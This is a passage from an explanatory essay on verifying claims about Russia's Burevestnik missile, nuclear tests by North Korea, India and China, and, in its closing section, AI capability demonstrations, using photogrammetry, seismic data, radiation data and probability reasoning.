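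President Vladimir Putin announced the missile in March 2018. According to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, he said it would have practically unlimited range and fly low on an unpredictable path. He also said the missile had reached its design capacity and provided the necessary propulsion during a test flight. The Barents Observer's *there is no reason for any state to have a nuclear powered* (2018) noted that this would require the reactor to have started, which nobody had confirmed. The film that accompanied the announcement shows the missile lifting off on ordinary fuel.

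On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a navy test range on the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. Russia never identified the weapon, but the United States said it was the Burevestnik. Hecla and Kemp (2026) set out the evidence about the cause in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*. Russia's weather service reported short-lived fission products (fragments of split uranium or plutonium atoms) in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, then later deleted the report. Doctors told journalists that the injured had caesium-137 on or in their bodies. Along the expected path of the plume, Russian radiation detectors that belong to the international network for detecting nuclear tests stopped transmitting data.

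Hecla and Kemp conclude that the test missile had a reactor on board, and that the reactor accidentally started a chain reaction while a team was recovering it. This is reasonable because short-lived fission products can't come from a reactor that has been off for a long time. Russia also had nothing to gain from staging this evidence and apparently tried to suppress some of it. But the accident doesn't show that the reactor had ever powered a missile in flight.

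Russia claimed a successful nuclear-powered flight of a cruise missile in October 2023 but published no new footage or specifications. On 26 October 2025, General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff, told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 km in 15 hours five days earlier. Liang and Karamitsu (2025) report in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* that he also said it had completed all its planned manoeuvres and shown a high ability to evade missile and air defences.

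### From a fire extinguisher to a reactor

Hecla and Kemp, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to work out what sort of engine the missile would need. They had a few official video clips, some satellite images and amateur photographs of equipment from the 2019 accident. They assumed that the clips show the missile's true size and shape, and that the missile gets most of its power from a reactor.

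Hecla and Kemp began with photogrammetry, which means measuring objects in pictures by comparing them with things of known size. In a clip of missiles in a factory, they identified a workshop desk, a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck, and looked up the dimensions of each. If a pallet truck 1.22 m long covers 122 pixels, an object that covers 950 pixels at the same distance from the camera is 9.5 m long. Few objects are at exactly the same distance, so the pair drew a perspective grid over each frame to show how quickly things appear to shrink with distance.

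Where sheets hid parts of the missile, Hecla and Kemp used blurrier shots of it in flight and limits set by other objects. The rear of the missile, for example, can't be wider than the canister that holds it. They estimated a length of 9.5 ± 0.32 m and a wingspan of 5.6 ± 0.18 m. The margins reflect how much the results varied when they repeated the measurements with different frames and grids. The margins don't cover a mistake that affects every frame, such as confusing the pallet truck with a slightly larger model, although using several reference objects makes that less likely. They also don't cover changes to the design since 2018, when Russia released the films.

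The missile's shape indicates that it flies below the speed of sound. It has long, moderately swept wings and a blunt body, like Russia's subsonic cruise missiles, while a supersonic missile would normally have short, thin, sharply swept wings. Hecla and Kemp checked this against film of the missile in flight, in which two rocket boosters leave dark puffs of exhaust. A few metres behind the missile, the puffs are nearly still in the air, so the gap between missile and puff grows at the missile's airspeed. Using the missile's length for scale, they estimated its speed at 0.79 ± 0.13 times the speed of sound. Their estimate depends on nobody having altered the film's playback speed.

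Next they needed the drag. An aircraft in steady, level flight needs enough lift to balance its weight and enough thrust to balance its drag. Drag follows from

drag = ½ × air density × speed² × reference area × drag coefficient

Hecla and Kemp estimated the drag coefficient with a method that Lockheed and NASA had developed from measurements on real aircraft. It adds up the friction on the body, wings and tail, the effects of flying near the speed of sound, and the extra drag from producing lift. Because the method was designed for piloted aircraft, Hecla and Kemp tried it on the American Tomahawk cruise missile, and the result agreed well with flight measurements.

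Film doesn't show a missile's weight, so Hecla and Kemp estimated the Burevestnik's from its wing area. They plotted weight against wing area for 13 missiles of similar shape and got 3,340 ± 804 kg, about a tonne for each square metre of wing. Comparing it with a single Russian missile, the Kh-101, gave 3,194 kg. The weight and drag together imply a thrust of about 3.45 ± 0.99 kilonewtons (kN) at cruising speed, or between a ninth and a tenth of the missile's weight. A nuclear jet engine of this kind needs roughly 1.25 megawatts (MW) of heat for each kilonewton, so the reactor would have to supply 4.3 ± 1.3 MW.

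The margin of error grows from about 3% for the length to 30% for the reactor's power. Most of the increase comes from the weight estimate, which is based on a comparison with other missiles. Better footage of the factory would therefore make the final figure only slightly more precise.

The same numbers nearly rule out a ramjet, the engine many observers had expected. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its forward speed to compress the incoming air. It works best at three to four times the speed of sound and poorly below the speed of sound. A ramjet would need more than 50 MW of heat to fly the Burevestnik at the speed in the film. To supply that, a reactor small enough to fit inside the missile would have to produce three to five times as much heat per unit of volume as any known air-cooled reactor. A turbojet avoids this problem by compressing the air with spinning blades.

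Hecla and Kemp are less sure how the heat reaches the air. They think air most likely flows straight through the reactor, because a sealed coolant loop between the reactor and the air would add weight and bulk. Hecla called the direct flow "almost certain" in Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026), but the paper concludes that the evidence isn't enough to settle the question.

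None of this can prove that the missile flew on nuclear power, because Hecla and Kemp assumed nuclear power in their calculations. If they had assumed an ordinary jet engine, the same measurements would have given nearly the same thrust, and they would have calculated a rate of fuel consumption instead of a reactor power. The flight footage doesn't help either, because the missile is still burning its rocket boosters. Hecla and Kemp suggest that the boosters may have been used in place of the reactor on a flight meant only to test the airframe. The War Zone's *Here Is How Russia’s Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Actually Works* goes too far in reporting that the two agree that the October 2025 test was a success and the first sustained nuclear-powered flight. Their paper treats the 15-hour flight as a Russian claim and cites Norwegian officials as evidence that a test took place.

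The calculation tested Russia's claim. If the necessary reactor had been twice as wide as the missile, either Russia's account would have been false or the films would have been misleading. A reactor of the right power does fit, which removes an objection to the claim but doesn't show that Russia has built one.

### What others observed in October 2025

Gerasimov's figures are little help in checking the flight. They imply an average speed of 933 km/h, close to the speed Hecla and Kemp derived from the film, but Russian officials know how fast their missile cruises and could have multiplied that speed by any number of hours to get a distance.

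Gerasimov and Putin did not say where the missile had flown. The Barents Observer's *No radiation measured in Norway after Putin's Burevestnik missile* (2025) found Russian aviation notices that closed a large area around Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, on the day of the test. Ships linked to the programme were waiting off both coasts, and aircraft from the armed forces and Rosatom, the state nuclear company, were at the local airfield. The archipelago is about 850 km long, so a 14,000 km flight would have required many loops around it or a longer route over northern Russia.

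The Barents Observer had been following the site since August by combining satellite images, ship tracking, aviation notices and coastal warnings, as it explains in *Norwegians fear radiation as Russia prolongs test-window for Burevestnik missile*. Russia issues the notices and sends the ships, so it could stage the activity, but keeping it up for months would be expensive. The activity is therefore good evidence that Russia meant to fly something, though it doesn't show what kind of engine was on board.

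The Barents Observer's *Burevestnik testing period extended till September 6* reports that in early September the United States sent a WC-135R, an aircraft that detects radioactive particles as it flies, over the eastern Barents Sea. Hecla and Kemp found in public flight-tracking data that aircraft of this type also moved to the region around the dates of the claimed tests. The U.S. Air Force's *WC-135W Constant Phoenix* describes their job as looking for signs of nuclear explosions above ground. Their presence suggests that American officials thought a release of radioactivity was possible, but not that they found one.

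The best outside evidence comes from Norway. The day after Gerasimov's report, Vice Admiral Nils Andreas Stensønes, head of the Norwegian Intelligence Service, the country's military intelligence agency, confirmed a new test launch of the missile on Novaya Zemlya, according to Radio Canada International's *Norway says Russia launched Burevestnik missile from Novaya Zemlya in Arctic* (2025). The agency's next annual assessment, *A global technology and arms race* (2026), describes the missile as nuclear-powered and says it travelled "several thousand kilometres" over the test site.

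That distance alone doesn't prove a reactor was running. Suppose a missile with the Burevestnik's shape and weight carries an economical small jet engine that burns 0.8 kg of fuel per hour for every kilogram-force of thrust. The thrust is about 1/9.5 of the missile's weight, so the missile burns 8.4% of its remaining weight per hour. If a third of its launch weight is fuel, which is near the practical limit, it can fly for about 4.8 hours and cover 4,500 km. A 15-hour flight would require about 72% of the launch weight to be fuel, leaving too little for the body, the engine and anything else. Jet fuel might just be enough for 4,000 km but not for 14,000 km, and "several thousand kilometres" could mean either.

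The Norwegian service may know more than it has published. Its description of the missile as nuclear-powered deserves weight because Norway is an adversary of Russia and has its own sensors close by. That description and the 2019 accident together make a nuclear-powered flight in October 2025 likely, but the exact figure of 14,000 km is still only Gerasimov's claim.

### Why Norway measured no radiation

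On the day of the announcement, Norway's radiation authority told the Barents Observer that its stations had measured nothing abnormal. That seems to be evidence against a reactor that Hecla and Kemp think probably leaves a radioactive trail. They calculate that neutrons escaping from the reactor would make the surrounding air radioactive, producing at least 5 terabecquerels (TBq) for every megawatt-hour. (One terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) At 4.3 MW, a 15-hour flight would produce more than 320 TBq, even if the fuel leaked nothing.

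An hour after it forms, at least 95% of this radioactivity comes from argon-41, which decays by half every 1.8 hours. The nearest station on the Norwegian mainland, at Svanvik, is about 900 km from the launch pad. A steady wind of 36 km/h blowing straight towards the station would take 25 hours to carry the gas there. By then the argon-41 would have fallen to about one part in 14,000 and spread through a large volume of air. Norway's stations also draw air through filters that catch particles but let argon through.

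Hecla and Kemp expect existing monitoring networks to be able to detect some of the products. They think argon-41 should remain detectable for many hours, and that small amounts of longer-lived krypton and carbon isotopes may also be useful tracers. Detecting these requires instruments that can measure gases, or an aircraft that gets there quickly. The particles that a Norwegian filter could catch would come from leaking fuel or worn engine parts. Hecla and Kemp didn't calculate the amounts of these particles because the amounts depend on details of the reactor that nobody outside Russia knows.

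The Norwegian announcement also came early. The authority changes its filters once a week and warned that any release would take a long time to arrive. Even if the missile had flown exactly as Russia claimed, the authority would very probably have had nothing to report five days later, so the clean result hardly counts against the claim.

A positive reading would also have needed careful interpretation. Instruments at Svanhovd, also on Norway's border with Russia, picked up traces of radioactivity in early 2018, and some people suspected the new missile. Such a reading could have come from somewhere else unless the isotopes pointed to a particular kind of source and the winds led back to the test site.

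### The claim that nobody could build it

In September 2024, Jamestown Foundation's *Launch Site of Russia’s Mythical Nuclear-Powered ‘Burevestnik’ Cruise Missile Allegedly Found* argued that the missile was "impossible to build". The article based this on the Buk, a Soviet satellite reactor that weighed more than a tonne and turned 100 kilowatts of heat into only 5 kilowatts of electricity. It concluded that a reactor able to drive a cruise missile would weigh many tonnes and be the size of a railway carriage.

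The article put the thrust of a typical cruise missile engine at 400 to 450 kilograms-force, or about 4 kN, which is close to Hecla and Kemp's 3.45 kN. The two analyses therefore differ mainly on how large a reactor is needed to produce that thrust. The Buk is a poor guide to reactor size because it lost 95% of its heat in making electricity and had to get rid of the waste heat in a vacuum. A nuclear jet engine uses the heat directly to expand air, which also cools the reactor. According to Michigan Public, the United States ran a nuclear ramjet on the ground in 1964 for five minutes at 513 MW. That engine was much larger and built for a much larger missile, but the test showed that a reactor can produce jet thrust.

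Jamestown was so certain the Burevestnik could not exist that it also dismissed other evidence. Two American researchers, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, had identified what they took to be a launch site for the missile under construction beside a nuclear warhead store at Vologda, north of Moscow. In its article, Jamestown rejected their reading while admitting that it had no satisfactory explanation for the building work. No evidence can move someone who gives a claim a probability of zero, since zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. An observer who had given the missile a 5% chance of being real, and thought such a site ten times as likely if it was real as if it wasn't, would have raised that estimate to about 34%.

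Just after the October 2025 announcement, Scientific American's *Here’s How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025) reported more careful doubts about the alleged breakthrough from Cheryl Rofer, a former chemist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Reactors are heavy, hot and complicated, and rain, gusts or birds could disturb the air flowing into one at low altitude. These are reasons to expect failures, and Hecla and Kemp cite a report of more than a dozen failed launches before 2020, although US intelligence described at least two as partial successes. A poor test record makes success on the next flight less likely, but not impossible.

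### Whether it would be any use

A 15-hour flight does not show that a missile is a good weapon. Nobody is known to have tried to shoot down a Burevestnik, which Putin called invulnerable to present and future defences. Lewis accepts that the missile is technically feasible, but he told the American broadcaster NPR, in a report that Michigan Public carried, that it seems "kind of useless".

The argument for the Burevestnik is that a missile with almost unlimited range can take an indirect route to its target. It could, for example, approach the United States from the south, where warning systems are weaker, and fly low the whole way. CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* explains that, because of the earth's curvature, a ground radar can detect a missile at typical cruising height only within about 40 km. At the Burevestnik's speed, that gives the radar's crew between two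 and three minutes' warning. The Norwegian Intelligence Service thinks the missile's extreme range lets it get round air and missile defences.

The sceptics reply that this helps only until somebody detects the missile. It flies no faster than an airliner, and defenders have shot down large numbers of ordinary cruise missiles in Ukraine, Israel and the Red Sea. Hecla and Kemp see nothing in its design that would make it harder to spot than a conventional cruise missile, and its size may make it easier. Satellites might also detect the heat of its boosters at launch. Every extra hour in the air gives the defender another chance to find it, which reduces the advantage of long range. The range is also limited, because radiation would gradually damage the engine and electronics. They expect the missile to last for tens to hundreds of hours.

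Even a Burevestnik that worked perfectly would add little to what Russia can already do. Its ballistic missiles can reach the United States in about half an hour, in numbers that no existing defence could stop, and CSIS concludes that the new missile doesn't change the nuclear balance. The Burevestnik could matter more if American defences became much better, and Hecla and Kemp see it partly as insurance against that. They also think Russia values the missile's power to frighten, which it can have even if it isn't practical.

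The Burevestnik cruise missile is not yet in service. In May 2026 Putin said that work on it was "in the final stage", though a few months earlier the Norwegian service had written that years of testing remained. In August both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record their test data, arrived on Novaya Zemlya, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian open-source analyst, told the outlet that this might mean another test was coming.

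## Checking nuclear test claims with seismic and radiation data

An underground nuclear explosion is easier to check than a low-flying missile because the state that sets it off cannot confine the evidence to its own territory. Instruments in other countries record the explosion's seismic waves within minutes, and radioactive gas sometimes leaks out and drifts across the border. Without seeing the device, outsiders can usually work out where and when it exploded and roughly how powerful it was.

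The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the main international network for verifying compliance with a 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty has not entered into force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. In February 2026, CTBTO executive secretary Robert Floyd (2026) counted 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Seismic stations provide most of the evidence on underground tests, while other facilities record sound in the oceans or the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactivity.

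Wind, waves and traffic keep every seismic station shaking slightly. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) explains how the CTBTO's software detects signals above this noise. It compares the average motion over a short recent window with the average over a longer one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set threshold. Many stations are arrays of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Adding their recordings together strengthens a signal that crosses all of them, while much of the noise cancels. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by at most the square root of the number of instruments, so 16 seismometers can at best detect a signal about a quarter as strong as the weakest that one seismometer could detect alone. The order in which the wave reaches the seismometers also shows which direction it came from.

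Analysts estimate the distance to the source from the time between the arrivals of two kinds of seismic wave. Compressional (P) waves travel at about 8 km/s over regional distances and shear (S) waves at about 4.5 km/s, so each second between their arrivals adds about 10 km. A gap of 100 seconds puts the source about 1,000 km away. A single array can therefore give a rough location. Analysts need several stations for an accurate one, because they must solve for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and time.

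### Explosion or earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and so produces mostly P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S waves. A high ratio of P to S waves therefore points to an explosion. A depth of 30 km rules out a nuclear test, since nobody can place a bomb that deep.

Analysts also compare an event's whole seismic recording with those of earlier events in the same area. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) makes this comparison for a magnitude 4.8 event near China's Lop Nor nuclear test site. The waveforms looked more like those of past earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests.

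None of these methods can tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. For that, outsiders need radioactivity.

### Radioactive gases

Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces several isotopes of xenon. This gas hardly reacts with anything and can escape through cracks in rock that traps most other fission products. Some CTBTO stations extract xenon from the air and measure its radioactivity. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts compare the proportions of the isotopes, which differ between sources and change as the gas decays. They also use weather models to trace where the air came from.

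Xenon from a nuclear test becomes harder to detect with time because it decays quickly. Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, and xenon-135 has one of nine hours. After North Korea's test of February 2013, a station in Japan detected xenon only 55 days later, possibly because someone had opened a tunnel and let the gas out. By then the xenon-133 had fallen to less than a thousandth of its original amount and the xenon-135 was gone, but the remaining isotopes were still consistent with an explosion on the test date. The network found no xenon that it could tie to North Korea's 2009 test, although the seismic signal was clear. A clean air sample is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, as it was in Norway after the Burevestnik flight.

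Xenon without a clear seismic signal is just as hard to interpret. Stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive material in May 2010, and the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer proposed that North Korea had secretly tested a small device. Christopher Wright examined this idea in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* (2013) by modelling winds and calculating how much of each xenon isotope should have been present. Seismologists later found a tiny event from that month near the test site, but disagreed about whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

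### From magnitude to yield

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, given as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. One kiloton (kt) is 1,000 tonnes. Seismologists estimate it from the body-wave magnitude, mb, which they calculate from the size of the P waves. Each extra unit of magnitude means waves ten times as large. A widely used formula, based on Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan, is

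mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The CTBTO measured North Korea's January 2016 test at a magnitude of about 4.85. Subtracting 4.45 and dividing by 0.75 gives 0.53, and 10 to the power of 0.53 gives a yield of about 3.4 kt. The same calculation gives about 160 kt for the September 2017 test, which had a magnitude of about 6.1.

A small difference in measured magnitude produces a large difference in estimated yield. The US Geological Survey put the two tests at 5.1 and 6.3, which would mean yields of about 7 kt and 290 kt. South Korea measured the 2017 test at 5.7 and announced a yield of 50 kt, close to the 46 kt that the formula gives. The agencies used different stations and corrected differently for the waves' path. A study of the site's earthquakes, reported in Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults*, cites a range of 100 to 250 kt for the 2017 test,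 which fits the CTBTO's magnitude well.

The formula's constants also depend on where the test takes place. For tests in hard rock in Nevada, seismologists have used 3.92 and 0.81 instead of 4.45 and 0.75, mainly because the hot mantle beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves. Those constants would put the January 2016 test at 14 kt, four times as much. North Korea's site is granite in a geologically stable region, so Kazakhstan is a better comparison than Nevada. Dry, porous rock at a test site also weakens the waves, because crushing the pores uses up energy.

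An explosion of a given yield produces smaller P waves when the device is buried more deeply, because the weight of the rock above resists its expansion. A common rule for keeping a test contained is a depth of about 120 m times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or about 180 m for 3.4 kt. North Korea's tunnels ran under a mountain with several hundred metres of rock overhead, so its smaller tests were probably somewhat stronger than the simple formula suggests. This is one reason published estimates for the January 2016 test go as high as about 10 kt.

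### The hydrogen bomb claims

North Korea said its January 2016 test was of a hydrogen bomb. In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion compresses and ignites a second stage, in which isotopes of hydrogen fuse. Yields are usually at least tens of times higher than 3 kt. The test was also about as strong as the 2013 test, which North Korea had not called a hydrogen bomb.

An observer might judge that a working two-stage weapon would have a 5% chance of producing a yield this low, and a simpler fission device an 80% chance. The low yield is then 16 times as likely with the simpler device, so an observer who had put the probability of a hydrogen bomb at 20% would lower it to about 1.5%.

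That result applies only to a two-stage weapon that worked as such weapons normally do. A two-stage weapon whose second stage failed to ignite would have left much the same seismic record. A boosted device, which is a fission bomb with a little hydrogen gas at its centre, would have too. The gas undergoes fusion and produces extra neutrons, which make the fission more efficient. North Korea could have tested either device and called it a hydrogen bomb. Engineers can also design a two-stage weapon to have a low yield, though this would be a strange choice for a first test.

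The yield of North Korea's September 2017 test was no longer a reason to doubt that the device was a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, but it didn't prove the design, since the United States reached 500 kt with a pure fission bomb in 1952. Hours before the test, North Korea published photographs of a peanut-shaped object. The shape was plausible for a two-stage weapon, but a workshop could make an empty casing that looked the same. The American bomb needed a great deal of highly enriched uranium, which North Korea had reason to save, so a two-stage weapon is more likely, though seismic data can't confirm it.

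### India's thermonuclear test

India exploded three nuclear devices at the same moment at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, on 11 May 1998. It claimed yields of 45 kilotons for a thermonuclear device, 15 kilotons for a fission device and 0.2 kilotons for a small one. Because the devices went off together, seismologists abroad could measure only the total yield.

A total yield of 60 kt should have produced a magnitude of about 5.8 under the Kazakhstan formula. The US Geological Survey measured 5.2, which corresponds to 10 kt. The seismologist Terry Wallace estimated the total at 10 to 15 kt, and Brian Barker and colleagues estimated it at 9 to 16 kt in *Science*. If the fission device produced its announced 15 kt, these estimates imply that the thermonuclear device produced almost nothing.

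Indian scientists replied that the waves from the two large explosions, about 1 km apart, had partly cancelled each other in some directions. This cancellation can't explain much at distant stations. The P waves that reach them leave the source steeply downwards, so one explosion's waves lag the other's by less than 0.1 seconds, while each wave lasts about a second. Two equal waves with that lag would lose at most about 5% of their combined height, or 0.02 of a magnitude unit. The Indian scientists also selected stations that gave an average magnitude of about 5.4. That magnitude implies 67 kt with the Nevada constants, which is close to the official total, but only 18 kt with the Kazakhstan constants. The official figure can therefore be right only if the high magnitude estimate is correct and the ground at the test site absorbs waves about as strongly as Nevada's.

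In August 2009 K. Santhanam, who had coordinated the test preparations on behalf of the defence ministry's research organisation, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen far short of its planned yield. He pointed out that the fission device had left a crater, while the shaft of the supposedly stronger thermonuclear device had survived with little damage. R. Chidambaram, who had led the atomic energy department in 1998, and Anil Kakodkar, its head in 2009, stood by the 45 kt figure. They attributed the missing crater to differences in depth and rock. They also said samples drilled from the site contained sodium-22 and manganese-54, which indicated the fast neutrons that fusion produces.

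Santhanam's claim is more credible because he had inside knowledge and was contradicting his own side. But he also wanted India to keep the option of further tests, and a failed device was a reason to keep it. Drilled samples are in principle better evidence than readings from distant seismometers, but outsiders have not been able to analyse India's. Traces of fusion in them would show only that some fusion took place, which would also be true of a boosted bomb or a second stage that partly failed. The public evidence therefore makes the official yield unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a thermonuclear design.

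Two days after the first explosions, India announced two more, of 0.5 and 0.3 kt. No seismic station abroad recorded them, not even a sensitive one in Pakistan. India said this was because it had fired them in loose sand, which absorbs much of the energy.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

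The CTBTO said the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Eleven days later, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw published more detail, saying that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nor, about 720 km away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). By 23 February, Yeaw was calling it a "probable explosion" in a speech covered by the Star Tribune.

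On 17 February, the day Yeaw first gave these details, Floyd confirmed that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18 universal time. This is consistent with his first statement, because the network can detect events too small to identify with confidence. The CTBTO is confident of identifying tests of about 500 tonnes or more. By the Kazakhstan formula, 500 tonnes corresponds to a magnitude of 4.2, while a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. The formula is unreliable for explosions this small, and Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, told Brumfiel the yield might be tens of tonnes.

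The threshold also varies from place to place. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, who thought that comparing signals with recordings of earlier tests might reveal new explosions of a few tonnes at known test sites. Kitov used this method to search three days of CTBTO data from June 2020 for events around Lop Nor, knowing only the date of the alleged test. His software found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, where the CTBTO's analysts had listed only one, a magnitude 3.87 event at a different time and place that Kitov considered too strong to be the alleged test. Most of the 30 occurred at hours that suggested mining and other industry, and no analyst had yet reviewed them. A more sensitive search produces more events that analysts must then identify.

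NORSAR found a signal at 09:18 with strong P waves and weak S waves, as an explosion would produce. But it had only one good station, and an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single station because it sends out stronger P waves in some directions than in others. NORSAR concluded it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test.

The location is also uncertain. The two sets of coordinates that Floyd published are about 60 km apart, and both are roughly 100 km from where China carried out its earlier underground tests. Stone (2026) notes in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* that an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two closely spaced shocks, as can ordinary earthquakes. A collapse would happen at the same spot as the explosion, but the 60 km gap doesn't rule one out, since an error of 4° or 5° in the direction measured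 at the Kazakh station would account for it. The coordinates are also too imprecise to show that the event happened at the test site.

Even if it was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. Christopher Wright, who had studied the 2010 case, told Stone that a few tonnes of chemical explosive could have caused it. Yeaw argued that the signal came from a single shot, unlike most mining blasts, but that doesn't rule out other chemical explosions. The United States set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*.

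Decoupling makes the yield almost impossible to determine. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarises, found that a cavity in salt had once reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of 70, and put the likely factor in hard rock at 20 to 40. China's past tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock, so a signal that looks like 5 tonnes could come from 100 to 200 tonnes, and one that looks like 30 tonnes from 600 to 1,200 tonnes. The magnitude is therefore compatible with a serious weapons test, a small chemical blast or no explosion at all.

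A cavity leaves other traces. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1 kt explosion would take a cavity with a radius of about 20 m. A 200-tonne explosion would need a radius of about 12 m, which would mean removing roughly 18,000 tonnes of granite. Satellites could see a new heap of that size, but China has been digging tunnels and shafts at Lop Nor for years, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way. Gas might also have leaked through cracks in the rock. The United States has not disclosed whether its sampling aircraft found any, and Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings.

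China had a reason to test, because it is enlarging its arsenal and has carried out only 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. The American government also had a reason to make the accusation, because President Trump had already ordered a return to testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. An outside observer can reasonably take the allegation seriously without believing it. The CTBTO's first statement does not rule out a test, because its network might fail to identify a decoupled explosion of a few hundred tonnes.

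China probably holds the best evidence. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Stone that Chinese seismologists surely have data from their own large network, which is mostly closed to outsiders. Yeaw said that China had refused to allow monitoring stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its Nevada site. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, in which teams could search for hidden cavities, but only once it is in force.

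Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that by October 2026 American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and that the United States was open to including test sites. Any xenon from the alleged June 2020 test decayed long ago. If the test took place, longer-lived radioactive debris would still be in the rock, but visitors would need to know where to drill and get China's permission.

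## What a demonstration of an AI system leaves out

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion with seismometers and a missile with radar, but they have no instrument that detects the test of an AI model. The model runs on chips in a data centre that looks the same from outside whatever software it is running. Satellite images can show roughly how big the building is and how much cooling it has. Size and cooling limit how much computing the owner can do there, but they don't reveal what the resulting model can do.

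A model also has no shape to measure. Hecla and Kemp could start from a fire extinguisher and estimate the power of a reactor because a missile needs wings of a certain size to stay in the air. A film of an AI system often shows little more than text on a screen, which could come from a model, a person typing in the next room or a script written the day before. The developer can also swap in a different model after the demonstration without any visible change.

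An AI model is easier to check than a missile in one respect, since anyone with access can run it thousands of times at little cost. When a developer restricts access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, most outsiders can't do this and see only what the developer chose to show. They need to find out how many attempts the developer made, who helped, under what conditions the system worked and what older tools would have achieved.

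### The number of attempts

Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time. Each attempt fails with a probability of 0.98, so 100 independent attempts all fail with a probability of 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.13. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, then over n attempts

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this model the result is 87%. Even 35 attempts give it a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, and the developer can keep the video of that attempt and delete the rest.

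This makes a film of a single success very weak evidence of reliability. Suppose the developer claims that the model succeeds 90% of the time, but the true rate might be only 2%. If the developer could make up to 100 attempts, a film of a success is almost certain at the 90% rate and 87% likely at the 2% rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. An observer who gave the claim a 20% chance should raise that to only 22%. If the developer had instead announced a single attempt in advance and made it in front of witnesses, a success would have a ratio of 45 and raise the 20% to 92%, even if the film of it were identical.

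The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a model that solves 2% of a large set of tasks may solve the same few tasks every time and never solve the others. Repeating a failed task 100 times would then not help.

Whether a 2% success rate is dangerous depends on the consequences of failure. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can run the model 100 times, test each result automatically and keep any that work. An intruder whose failures set off alarms may get only one attempt. For a few outputs, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check, the number of earlier failures doesn't matter.

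Most practical uses need a system that works nearly every time, and small error rates compound over a long job. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it would complete five steps without a mistake 86% of the time, but 20 steps only 54% of the time. A film of one successful run would not show how often the system fails.

### Help from people and prior knowledge

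In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced the discovery of an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

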